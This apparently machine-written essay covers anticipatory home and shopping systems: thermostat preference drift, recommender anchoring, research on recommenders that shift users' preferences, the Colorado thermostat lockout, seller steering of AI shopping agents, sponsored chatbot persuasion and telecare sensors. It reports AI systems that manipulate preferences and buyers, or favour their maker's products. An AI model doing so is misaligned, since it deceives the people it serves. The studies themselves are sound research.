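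The model is too simple because nothing in it stops the drift. After 50 weeks the person would prefer 11 °C. If a fifth of the accumulated shift wore off each week, the preference would level off at 20 °C, where the weekly recovery cancels out the weekly push of 0.2 °C. How far a real person would drift therefore depends on how quickly the shift wears off.

The drift also depends on how much discomfort people will accept, which may vary with how much control they think they have. The International Energy Agency's *Residential behaviour changes lead to a reduction in heating and cooling energy* reports that people stay comfortable over temperature variations four to five times as large at home as in commercial buildings. The reasons aren't fully understood, but the agency points to people's perceived control over their surroundings. If that is right, a household that feels its thermostat has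 taken over might tolerate less discomfort than before, which would limit the drift.

The nearest real counterpart to the model is Seasonal Savings, a feature that Nest offers to owners through a message on the thermostat. If they accept, the software changes their schedule in small steps over three weeks, learning when and by how much it can adjust the temperature without making them uncomfortable. The *Southern California Gas Company Winter Seasonal Savings Pilot Plan* (2016), the utility's proposal for a trial among its customers, set three targets: more than half of the customers should enrol, fewer than 5 per cent should leave early, and the energy used for heating and cooling should fall by more than 2 per cent. The utility also planned to survey customers' opinions.

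Nest's own evaluation of the feature, which SoCalGas attached to the plan, covers Massachusetts in early 2015. On the 20,104 thermostats that completed the three weeks, the average scheduled temperature fell from 65.1°F to 63.8°F (18.4°C to 17.7°C), a net reduction of 1.35°F (0.75°C) compared with Nest thermostats in neighbouring states. Eight weeks later, the net reduction had shrunk to 0.67°F (0.37°C). Most of the rebound happened in the first two or three weeks, as some owners returned to roughly their old schedules while many others kept the new ones. Nest estimated that the feature reduced heating use by about 3.5 per cent over the rest of the winter.

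By coincidence, the imaginary thermostat also lowers the room by about this much in three weeks, from 21 °C to 20.2 °C. If the thermostat then stayed at 20.2 °C, the imaginary person would go on adapting and never turn it up again. The real households reversed about half of the reduction, so they seem to have adapted less than the imaginary person does. But the weather may also have contributed. Record snowfall closed schools and businesses, and Nest suspected that this led people to return to warmer settings.

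The half that remained doesn't prove that people adapted either. The software made its largest cuts at night, by more than 2°F on average, and cut by less than 1°F in the middle of the day. People asleep under a duvet may not notice a cooler bedroom, let alone come to prefer it. Others may have kept the new schedule for any of the reasons people keep defaults. The evaluation tracked the thermostats' programmed settings, and nobody asked the owners what temperature they now preferred.

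Seasonal Savings also differs from the model in two ways that matter to its users: the owners had agreed to it, and it stopped after three weeks. A system that started again every month, treating each lower setting as the new baseline, would be much closer to the imaginary thermostat.

### Anchoring a preference that isn't there yet

Most people know roughly how warm they like a room, but they are less likely to have an opinion of a television programme they have never seen. They may form one on the spot, starting from whatever number they see, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

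*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this question. In one, people saw how many stars a recommender system predicted they would give a television programme, then watched the programme and rated it out of five. The researchers had raised the system's true prediction by 1.5 stars for some viewers and lowered it by 1.5 stars for others. Viewers who saw the raised prediction gave ratings that were on average 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who saw the lowered one gave ratings 0.12 below it, a difference of about half a star. Viewers who saw the true prediction gave much the same ratings as viewers who saw none.

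In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes. Their ratings moved in the same direction as the researchers' changes to the predicted rating, by about 0.35 stars on average for each star of change. The effect again varied widely between people, and a few showed no effect or a slightly reversed one.

The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so seeing a number wasn't its only cause. This suggests that better predictions may not solve the problem. People will trust an assistant that is usually right, and its occasional wrong suggestions may then influence them more.

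A rating is only a rough measure of liking, and people gave theirs straight after watching. They might have enjoyed the programme no more than anyone else and put down a number close to the one they had seen. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of this line of research, adds that recommendations also influenced how much people were willing to pay. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the effect, but it doesn't show what the same people would choose a month later.

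Anchoring distorts the data a system learns from, whether or not it changes people's tastes. Suppose that someone would give a film three stars without seeing a prediction, and the system shows a prediction of four. If this raises the rating by 0.35 stars, the person gives the film 3.35. The prediction then appears to be off by 0.65 stars instead of a full star, so the system looks more accurate than it is and goes on to recommend more films of a kind the person doesn't especially like.

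Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm for this and found it "very problematic", most likely because anchoring affects different people and items so differently. The paper stresses the importance of avoiding the bias when the ratings are collected. A film site can do that by hiding its prediction until people have rated the film. An anticipatory assistant has less opportunity to avoid the bias, because its suggestion comes before the person has asked for anything.

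### Fewer occasions to find out

People learn some of what they want by having to choose. Sal might run out of coffee one morning, drink tea instead, and discover that she prefers it. If her clock makes sure there is always coffee, she may never discover this.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Sal tries tea on any morning when no coffee is waiting. Without the clock, she has 365 such mornings a year and will almost certainly try it. If the clock has coffee ready on 98 per cent of mornings, she has only about seven, and the chance that she gets through the year without trying tea is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. Tea is still available, and she may be perfectly happy with her coffee, but she has less information about her own tastes than she would have had without the clock, and the clock has less data about them too.

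Direct evidence for this route is scarce. *The Limits of Defaults* cites an experiment on donation that suggests how much a moment of choice can matter. In it, 82 per cent of people agreed to donate when they were donors by default, 42 per cent when they were not, and 79 per cent when they had to choose with no default. The opt-in result alone would have suggested that most people were unwilling. Being asked may have revealed a willingness to donate or created it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

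Anticipation can also spare people decisions they don't need to keep making, such as how bright the hallway should be each autumn, and they may use the time to learn something more interesting about themselves. The loss of choice is more serious when people develop their tastes through choosing, as they do with what they read, cook or listen to, and when their circumstances are changing. The Nest owners who hadn't looked at their schedules for a year had probably lost very little, unless what they wanted had changed.

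Researchers could test for this fairly cheaply by switching off the automation for one week each season in randomly chosen homes and seeing whether people went back to the same settings. If most did, the automation would not have hidden much.

### Measuring a shift

To detect a preference shift, a designer needs some idea of what people would have wanted without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this before a system is released. They use records of what an existing recommender showed people and what those people chose to train a model that predicts how a person's preferences will change in response to what they see. They can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change with a new recommender.

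Deciding whether a predicted shift is harmful is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining harmful shifts and instead define a few "safe" ones, such as no change at all, or the change that would occur if people saw a random selection of content. They call the second *natural preference shift*, as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance between the system's effect and a safe shift is then:

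D = sum over time of [value of what the person chose, judged by their actual preferences − value of the same things, judged by their safe preferences]

If D is large, the person likes what they are getting mainly because their preferences have changed. In the heating example, the room is 0.4 °C from the person's current preference each week, but its distance from their original preference of 21 °C grows from 0.4 °C in the first week to 2.2 °C in the tenth.

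Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning (a kind of trial-and-error training) to maximise engagement over a longer period. They also trained a version of the second with a penalty for departing from safe shifts. The average scores were:

| Content judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
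|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best of the three on the usual measure, shown in the top row. But it did this by driving users towards one set of preferences that were easier to satisfy, and its content had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree, although it didn't plan ahead. The imaginary thermostat doesn't plan ahead either, since it follows the same simple rule every week.

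The penalised version did well in the lower two rows partly because the researchers had trained it on those measures. Its loss of about 30 per cent of the engagement is more informative. The researchers built the simulation to reward the system for shifting preferences, and they caution that this won't be true of every real system. They also had to assume a particular relationship between preferences and choices.

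A home needs a different baseline, because living with random temperatures would not show what a household naturally prefers. Similar households with manual thermostats would be a reasonable comparison. This comparison could show an average shift across many homes, but not what any one family would have wanted.

Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The studies of defaults and thermostats above don't fill this gap for anticipatory systems. The Nest study followed thermostat schedules for eight weeks, and the six-month result comes from printers, which were not anticipatory, so neither can show how living with an anticipatory system for years changes what people want.

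### Which preferences should the system serve?

Even with perfect measurements, "serve the user's preferences" is a clear instruction only if those preferences stay the same whatever the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the system's actions can change them.

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step is a *Markov decision process*. Each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and the system tries to earn as much as possible in total. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ comes with its own way of scoring actions, and the system's actions can change θ. The designer must then decide which θ does the scoring. Two obvious candidates are the person's preferences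 at each moment and their preferences at the start:

- Current preferences: maximise the sum of R(θₜ), the reward at each step as judged by the person at that step
- Initial preferences: maximise the sum of R(θ₀), the reward at each step as judged by the person at the beginning

A system that serves whatever preferences a person has at each moment can go badly wrong if it can also change those preferences. One paper gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score being shown one at −100. Seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then score each further one at +100. If the system maximizes his total score over three or more steps, it will convert him, because the later rewards outweigh the initial penalty.

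Sticking to initial preferences avoids that, but if Bob is already a believer when the system arrives, the system will work to keep him one. This approach can even make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it despite his unhappiness.

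Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. The heating example is ambiguous in this sense. Suppose that discomfort is simply the gap between the room and the preferred temperature, added up over the ten weeks:

| Judged by | Room stays at 21 °C | Room lowered in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always prefers 21 °C | 0 | 13 |
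| Someone who always prefers 19 °C | 20 | 7.4 |
| The person's current preference each week | 0 | 4 |

The person would choose the first column at the start and the second after adapting. Staying at 21 °C is better when judged week by week, but only because the table leaves out energy. Suppose that lowering the room by one degree for a week saves energy worth half as much as a degree of discomfort. The steps then save 6.5 units and, because the person adapts, cause only 4 units of discomfort, so a system that serves current preferences will lower the temperature. Judged by the original preference, the same steps cause 13 units of discomfort, which outweighs the savings.

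The paper compares eight possible objectives, all of which have flaws. Relying on the person's final judgement gives the system a strong incentive to influence that judgement. Considering only the immediate future removes some, but not all, of the incentives to influence people, and makes the system less useful. Forbidding any departure from how preferences would have changed naturally may leave the system able to do almost nothing, and rules out influence that people want, such as a good teacher's.

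A more permissive proposal allows any policy that is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This allows some influence, but it can be very restrictive. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. The proposal also rules out the stepwise cooling, because the person who prefers 21 °C would rather the thermostat had not cooled the room.

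Mathematics alone can't determine which preferences deserve priority because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, depending on the situation they represent. Someone who came to enjoy a cooler house and lower bills might be grateful for a change they didn't request, but whether it wronged them is a separate moral question. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without first agreeing on a theory of such changes.

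Knowing what the person wanted at the start can remove some of the ambiguity. If someone who likes 21 °C asks for help getting used to 19 °C, their original preferences include the wish to change, and the same ten weeks of small steps help them do what they wanted.

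## When the system also serves other household members, utilities or sellers

The sensor in Sal's mattress detects movement, but not who is moving. If Sal shares her bed, the restless sleeper could be her partner, who doesn't drink coffee. Even if the clock correctly predicts that Sal wants a cup, the coffee grinder will wake them both. The partner's lost sleep, like Sal's dislike of having the clock decide for her, is a reason not to brew, however confident the prediction. A large enough loss would rule out brewing altogether. Data about Sal's mornings can't determine how much her partner's sleep should count.

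When a system that infers needs affects several people, it has to put some people's needs before others'. Often nobody makes this choice deliberately, and it may depend on who installed the app or whose phone receives the notifications. Organisations outside the home can also have a stake in what the system does, such as an electricity company that wants less demand on hot afternoons or a shop that wants sales.

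### The person who sets it up

*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *pilot users*, who add new functions to a smart home, from *passenger users*, who don't. The people who configure the devices often end up with more control over them than anyone else in the household. Earlier work on this problem includes *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019), on how people interact in smart homes with several users.

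Software that learns can widen the gap. Suppose a thermostat averages the temperatures people choose. One person uses the app to request 20 °C nine times in a month. The other prefers 23 °C but has to walk to the hall to change the setting, and does so only twice. The thermostat will settle on (9 × 20 + 2 × 23) / 11, or about 20.5 °C, which is below the 21.5 °C midpoint between their preferences. If the thermostat can't tell them apart, its log will look like that of one person who usually wants 20 °C and occasionally wants 23 °C.

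Recent evidence on this is thin. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them about when they use physical switches, manufacturers' apps or central hubs such as Google Home. In a talk on the paper, the researchers quote a participant who says that after adding a routine in the Tapo app, "[my wife] can't change it". If the app ties each routine to one account, that alone would prevent her from changing it, even if neither spouse wanted this.

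The study wasn't designed to compare installers with the people they live with, so it can't show how common such cases are. Researchers could test this directly by interviewing everyone in a home separately, asking which of last month's automatic actions each person would have stopped, and checking whether that person could have stopped them.

Zaidi and colleagues also found that people fall back on physical controls when their routines fail. A wall switch also works for anyone in the room, including guests. Software permissions are harder to get right. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) points out that smart homes often lack basic access controls for multiple users. But somebody has to administer those controls, and in the worst case that person could use them to spy on the others or lock them out.

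### The Colorado thermostat lockout

According to Boston 25 News, the utility Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Colorado pays customers $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In return, Xcel may adjust their thermostats on the hottest days of summer to ease the load on the grid.

Xcel declared an energy emergency on Tuesday 30 August 2022, when a heatwave coincided with the loss of a power plant. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Xcel confirmed that 22,000 enrolled customers had been unable to change their thermostats for hours, and some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). One customer, named Talarico, found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) when it was 90°F (32°C) outside. "Normally, when we see a message like that, we're able to override it," he said.

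News reports differ on how many people were in the programme. Boston 25 News gives a total of 22,000 members, while KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) gives roughly 45,600, which would mean that Xcel locked about half of the members' thermostats. KNSI also reports that some customers felt "dumb" for signing up.

Xcel's Emmett Romine replied that "It's a voluntary program" and that customers choose to join because of the incentives, KGUN 9 reported in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during energy emergency*. He had a point, since the customers had taken the money and a power cut would have hurt people outside the programme. But this was the first lockout in the programme's six years. Until that very hot afternoon, Talarico's experience had taught him that he could refuse when it mattered.

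If people can opt out of each event, the utility is less certain how much electricity use will fall. AC Rewards apparently allowed this on ordinary days, and Nest's Seasonal Savings also let customers leave early. People could likewise override the price-responsive thermostats that Blonz and colleagues studied, but rarely did. If one household in ten overrides an event, a utility can get the same reduction by enrolling about 24,400 households instead of 22,000. At Xcel's rates, the extra households would cost about $244,000 in enrolment payments and $61,000 a year after that.

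People have the most reason to override on the hottest days, when the utility most needs them not to. If half of them did, the utility would need 44,000 households enrolled to get the same reduction. Nobody knows what share would have overridden in Colorado that afternoon, because the customers had no way to do so. A utility that needs a guaranteed reduction could offer the locked version as a separate contract, at a higher price.

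### How sellers can steer a shopping agent

When an AI agent shops for someone, it reads the listings, compares products and places the order. The buyer may never see the page that influenced the choice. Sellers and shopping sites can therefore affect what a person buys by changing what the agent reads.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured this with a mock online shop. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices and ratings, and added labels at random, so that they could isolate the effect of each. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time, the labels changed the figure as follows:

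| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

In the researchers' statistical model, a label multiplies the odds that the agent will choose the product. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" multiplies them by about 2.9 (e^1.06), so odds of 1 to 9 become 2.9 to 9. A seller with that label could charge 92 per cent more and keep the same share of Claude's purchases.

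Position also affected what the agents bought. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced this effect. Telling them to prioritise price as well greatly reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label on their choices.

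These models are now old, but a later poster from the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports label effects in the same directions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) draws the worrying implication that agents may discount ordinary advertising labels but give extra weight to signals that look independent or authoritative. The shopping site chooses the "Overall Pick", so an agent that distrusts advertisers may give the site more influence.

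Such a label may contain real information about quality, so trusting it isn't necessarily a mistake. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, partly avoid this problem by testing some phrases that change the wording but not the facts. In one test, a product's listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", while its rival's said that one in ten buyers returns it. The researchers raised the first product's price until the agent chose it only half the time, and used this premium to measure the phrase's influence. It was one of the largest premiums in the study.

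The method also detects differences that choice rates alone miss. At equal prices, agents chose the promoted product at least 95 per cent of the time in six of the tests, but the premiums ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. Most of the models tested were again older, such as GPT-4o.

### Do newer agents resist?

More recent models do better, but are far from perfect. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one product that was best by every criterion in the user's request. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with the same products and prices that used eight common sales methods, including sponsored placement, charges shown late and preselected extras. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time in the neutral version and 17.3 per cent of the time in the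 version with the sales methods.

Sponsored placement did the most damage by itself. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, agents bought it in 48 of 60 attempts, compared with none before. Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose a product, but they measured the label's effect at a fixed position. The two findings are consistent because an advertiser buys a better position along with the label, and the position can increase sales much more than the label reduces them.

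More reasoning helped GPT-5.6-Sol resist steering in the general-retail marketplace, where it bought the best product 51.7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 90 per cent at high effort. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found across 7,000 sessions that position affected agents' choices mainly at lower effort. They also found that human shoppers searched less than the agents did, and that the shoppers' attention depended more on where a product appeared. Delegating to an agent could therefore leave some people less exposed to this kind of steering than if they shopped for themselves. But longer reasoning costs the agent's operator more, and the buyer may not know which setting the operator has chosen.

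High effort did not overcome the steering when the catalogue was large. With 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best product 90 per cent of the time in the neutral shop, but in none of 50 attempts in the steered one. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

Li and colleagues then gave the agent a tool to check, before buying anything, whether it had searched enough and whether missing facts could change its choice. This raised its success rate from zero to 66.7 per cent, and adding a fixed written record of the user's request raised it to 80 per cent. Giving similar advice in the prompt achieved only 13.3 per cent.

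The steered marketplaces were deliberately designed as a hard test. They used all eight methods at once and never promoted the best product. Real shops sometimes promote good products, so losses should be smaller there. Companies have also released stronger models since, and the trend across generations suggests that these models would resist steering better.

### When the assistant's operator benefits

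The company that runs an assistant can have its own interest in what people buy. Suppose that one kettle is worth $40 more to a buyer than it costs, and another is worth $34 more, but the second kettle's seller pays the company a $10 commission. If the assistant counts each dollar of commission as 70 cents of benefit to the buyer, the second kettle scores 34 + 0.7 × 10 = 41, against 40 for the first, so the assistant chooses it. The buyer loses $6 but gets a good kettle, so they have no reason to complain. Fifty such purchases in a year would cost them $300.

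Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot can sell to people who make the final choice themselves. In two experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers each picked a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when they used a search engine that ranked those books higher, and a similar 26.8 per cent of the time when they used a chatbot that only displayed them first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2 per cent. Fewer than one in four of the people it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

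*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. It re-examines an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. The best countermeasure was a short instruction from the user, which reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and eliminated them in two from OpenAI. Asking for a table of the options can be enough. This probably works because the model already has the better flight among its options, whereas in the large steered catalogue the best product was on a page that the agent never opened.

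An assistant may be biased even if nobody has instructed it to favour a product. Latent Space, a technology publication, found that models asked to recommend a coding agent tend to favour their own maker's product, although some GPT models recommended Claude.

Meta, which makes most of its money from targeted advertising, launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. Muse can buy things for its users. Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that it keeps people's conversations away from its advertising systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) calls this promise "a policy rather than a property of the system", at least until Meta releases a planned version whose workspace the company can't observe. Meta could change the policy, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether the company follows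 it. The promise also concerns where people's information goes and doesn't determine which shop Muse buys from. In the experiments above, sellers could influence agents without any help from the operator.

### What people can agree to at sign-up

Consent at sign-up can cover much of what the system does later. Someone who accepts a warmer house on a few afternoons in exchange for $25 a year, knowing they won't be able to override the thermostat, has made a reasonable bargain even if they regret it on the day.

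Account holders can't agree to trade comfort for a rebate on behalf of everyone else in the home. A lodger in Colorado would have been just as hot as the account holder but wouldn't necessarily have received any of the rebate. Krištopaitytė (2026) raises a similar concern about Muse in *Meta Muse AI agent may expose non-users' private data*. Muse may store information about its users' friends and relatives, who have no way to opt out.

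Consent can also go out of date. Allouah and colleagues found that updating a model can drastically change which products it buys, even when the shop stays the same. Being happy with an assistant's purchases before an update does not amount to agreeing to whatever it buys afterwards.

A warning at the start does not do much to protect people either. Salvi and colleagues warned one group of readers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning.

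Readers could also exchange their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, depending on the group. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share keeping their book hardly changed among people who had used the search engine. Among those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, it fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. The fall was just as large in the group that had received the warning and seen the labels. The researchers suspect that these readers noticed the labels but didn't consider them when judging whether the chatbot was biased.

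## Sensor monitoring and care of older people at home

Relatives or a care service often choose the sensors in an older person's home and receive the alerts. The resident may have agreed to this, but someone else interprets the data and decides what to do. A thermostat that infers a need for warmth can turn on the heating itself, whereas a sensor system that infers a fall has to call someone to help.

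### From a door sensor to a phone call

In Britain this equipment is called *telecare*. Its most basic form is the pendant alarm, a button that people wear and press to call for help. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) puts the number of British users at 1.5 million. A pendant works only when pressed, so it can't help someone who is unconscious or has left it beside the bed. Newer equipment, meant to cover such cases, includes fall detectors, movement sensors, and sensors that detect whether a person is in a bed or chair.

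Some of these devices, such as smoke detectors, need no information about the resident. Others compare current activity with the resident's routine. QuietCare, a commercial system in the United States, uses a temperature sensor and sensors on the bathroom door, bedroom door, front door and refrigerator. According to *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019), it triggers an alert if nobody passes the bedroom door in the morning, if someone stays in the bathroom too long, or if nothing moves in the home for a long time. Relatives and social workers can also look up changes from the resident's normal pattern.

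Suppose that an 81-year-old called Ruth first passes her bedroom door at 7:40 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 minutes. If her times follow a normal distribution and an alarm goes off when she hasn't passed the door by 8:30, two standard deviations after the average, there will be about eight false alarms a year. Waiting until 8:55, or three standard deviations, cuts this to about one every two years, but if she has fallen, she will lie there for another 25 minutes.

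Real mornings are less regular than a normal distribution, so this trade-off may be worse than it looks. Ruth may sleep until ten after a bad night, for example. False alerts also add up across rules. Five unrelated rules, each wrong on 2.3 per cent of days, would produce false alerts on about 40 days a year.

Designers also have to choose which earlier period to treat as "normal". If Ruth's night-time trips to the bathroom rise steadily from one to four over a year, her doctor would probably want to know. Software that compares each month with the one before will detect a rise of only a quarter of a trip and treat it as noise. Using the first month as the baseline for the whole year would reveal the change, but the software may then also report every harmless habit she has picked up since.

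An alert usually goes to a call centre. QuietCare's operators contact the resident first, then the family, and in some cases the emergency services if nobody answers. English telecare services work similarly, but staff can also speak to the resident through a base unit in the home.

### What a false alarm costs

Missing a fall is so much worse than making an unnecessary phone call that a system should raise the alarm even when a fall is unlikely. Suppose that prompt help after a fall does 200 times as much good as a needless call does harm. Under Horvitz's rule, the system should then send an alert when the probability of a fall is above 1 / (1 + 200), or about 0.5 per cent, even though an alert at that threshold will be false about 199 times out of 200. Because falls are rare and the threshold is low, a sensible system will produce mostly false alerts. In a three-month British pilot of alerts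 based on unusual movement or a lack of movement, 46 of the 61 alerts were false. Participants accepted a few false alerts but found it intrusive to get too many.

Breaking down Ruth's door needs stronger evidence. If doing so needlessly causes 20 times as much harm as a needless call, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 200), or about 9 per cent. The higher threshold is a good reason to escalate in stages. Suppose an alert means a 2 per cent chance that Ruth has fallen, and that she would fail to answer the phone 80 per cent of the time after a fall and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If she doesn't answer, the chance that she has fallen rises to about 7.5 per cent. That is enough to ring a neighbour who has a key, but not quite enough to break down the door.

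The weak point is that Ruth may be out. An empty flat produces no movement and no answer, so an unanswered call doesn't help an operator tell a fall from a trip to the shops. If anything, it makes the trip more likely, because a person who has fallen may still reach the phone. A sensor on the front door helps only if the software correctly works out whether she was entering or leaving.

A Korean-speaking QuietCare user was out when a false alert brought an emergency crew to her flat, and they broke the door to get in. The building's superintendent told her to pay for the door, and she didn't speak enough English to argue. When Berridge and colleagues interviewed her two years later, she had given up the system and was still visibly upset.

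Most false alerts did less damage than that, but they still interrupted residents' children at work or sent them on long drives to check on a parent who was fine. Residents minded this a great deal. Social workers said that the parents asked to stop the service, never the children. Chinese and Korean residents in particular often quit because they didn't want to be a burden, even though the system was meant to reassure families.

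A needless ambulance call-out harms the resident, their family and the ambulance crew, whereas a needless pot of coffee mostly bothers the person it was made for. The company that sets the threshold for raising an alarm may bear little of that harm, but it is partly blamed if it misses a fall. It therefore has reason to set the threshold lower than the family would.

### The English trial

England's Department of Health set up the Whole System Demonstrator programme in 2006 because public services were buying telecare without good evidence that it worked. The programme's telecare trial recruited 2,600 people with social care needs, whose average age was 75, through 217 general practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. The researchers randomised practices instead of individuals. Participants at some practices got telecare straight away, while those at the others continued with their usual care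 and were offered telecare a year later.

People in the telecare group received a base unit, a pendant and an average of about four other devices, which local staff chose from a list of up to 27. Nearly everybody had a device to monitor their own safety, but only 23 per cent had a fall detector. Usual care could include a pendant or a smoke alarm, so the trial measured the effect of adding newer equipment to these older devices.

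Steventon and colleagues had usable records for 2,426 people. After 12 months the results were:

| | Telecare | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Emergency admissions per person | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Moved permanently to a care home | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Weeks with paid care at home, per person | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Died | 8.7% | 8.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant before adjustment. The difference in hospital admissions became significant when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and earlier use of services, but not when they adjusted for a score that predicts emergency admissions. Because this result depends on the choice of adjustment, it is a weak basis for policy. The higher rate of emergency admissions isn't good evidence of harm either, because the telecare group already had more of them in the three months before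 the trial.

The hospital result is fairly informative because the data rule out a reduction of more than about 13 per cent, and the trial's designers had decided beforehand that a relative change of 17.5 per cent would matter.

The care-home result, which bears most directly on whether telecare lets people stay at home, is far weaker. The percentages represent roughly 37 people in one group and 40 in the other, and are consistent with telecare cutting moves to care homes by 45 per cent or raising them by 43 per cent. A trial would need about 13,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a cut of a quarter, from 3.2 to 2.4 per cent, and more if it randomised by practice. Steventon and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have been at high risk of moving to a care home, and that any benefit might take more than a year to appear. Both explanations are plausible and would justify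 another trial, but neither shows that telecare works.

*The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being* (Hirani, Beynon and colleagues, 2013) reports a separate questionnaire study within the trial. It analysed 873 people who answered at the start and at least once more, after four or 12 months. On a standard measure of mental quality of life, the telecare group scored 43.7 and the usual-care group 40.5, after adjustment. The researchers call this a small effect and think people may have felt safer.

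That explanation fits what older people say in interviews, but the finding is fragile. It was the only significant difference between the groups across six measures. If telecare had no effect and the measures were unrelated, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one difference this strong. Participants also knew whether they had the equipment, and some left the study because they no longer wanted to be in the group without it. Disappointment could have lowered that group's scores. However, symptoms of depression were also lower with telecare and only just missed significance, which makes chance a little less likely as the explanation.

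### Refusing, quitting and working around it

Unlike people who join a telecare trial, most residents of the buildings Berridge and colleagues studied had not agreed to telecare. A non-profit landlord had offered QuietCare in six large buildings for low-income older people for six years, at a subsidised price of $5 to $15 a month. The researchers interviewed 15 of the 23 residents then using it, five of the eight who had quit in the previous year, and 21 relatives and staff.

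According to the social workers, none of the more than 200 Russian-born residents had ever agreed to sensor monitoring. Most already had an emergency button paid for by Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and they thought that an old person who needed help should get a human helper. One social worker summed up their attitude as "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?" One Russian resident was furious that a neighbour who needed a home aide had been offered only sensors.

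Some Chinese and Korean residents had thought about the purpose of the monitoring, which was to find them quickly in an emergency, and objected to it. They didn't want anyone to rush in and prolong a life that illness had badly damaged. A designer would probably assume that everyone wants to be found quickly.

Some residents who accepted the system hadn't wanted it. A Chinese-speaking social worker admitted that her clients disliked it and had accepted it because she was the one promoting it. Staff also avoided the words "monitoring" and "watching", and compared the sensors to the ones that open automatic doors. *Decision Making and Use of Remote Monitoring Technology*, Berridge's doctoral thesis on the same system, traces some of this to supervisors, who pressed the social workers to sign up largely uninterested residents. The number of subscribers in such a building is therefore poor evidence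 of what its residents want. It is also unclear whether people gave informed consent to monitoring if nobody had used the word.

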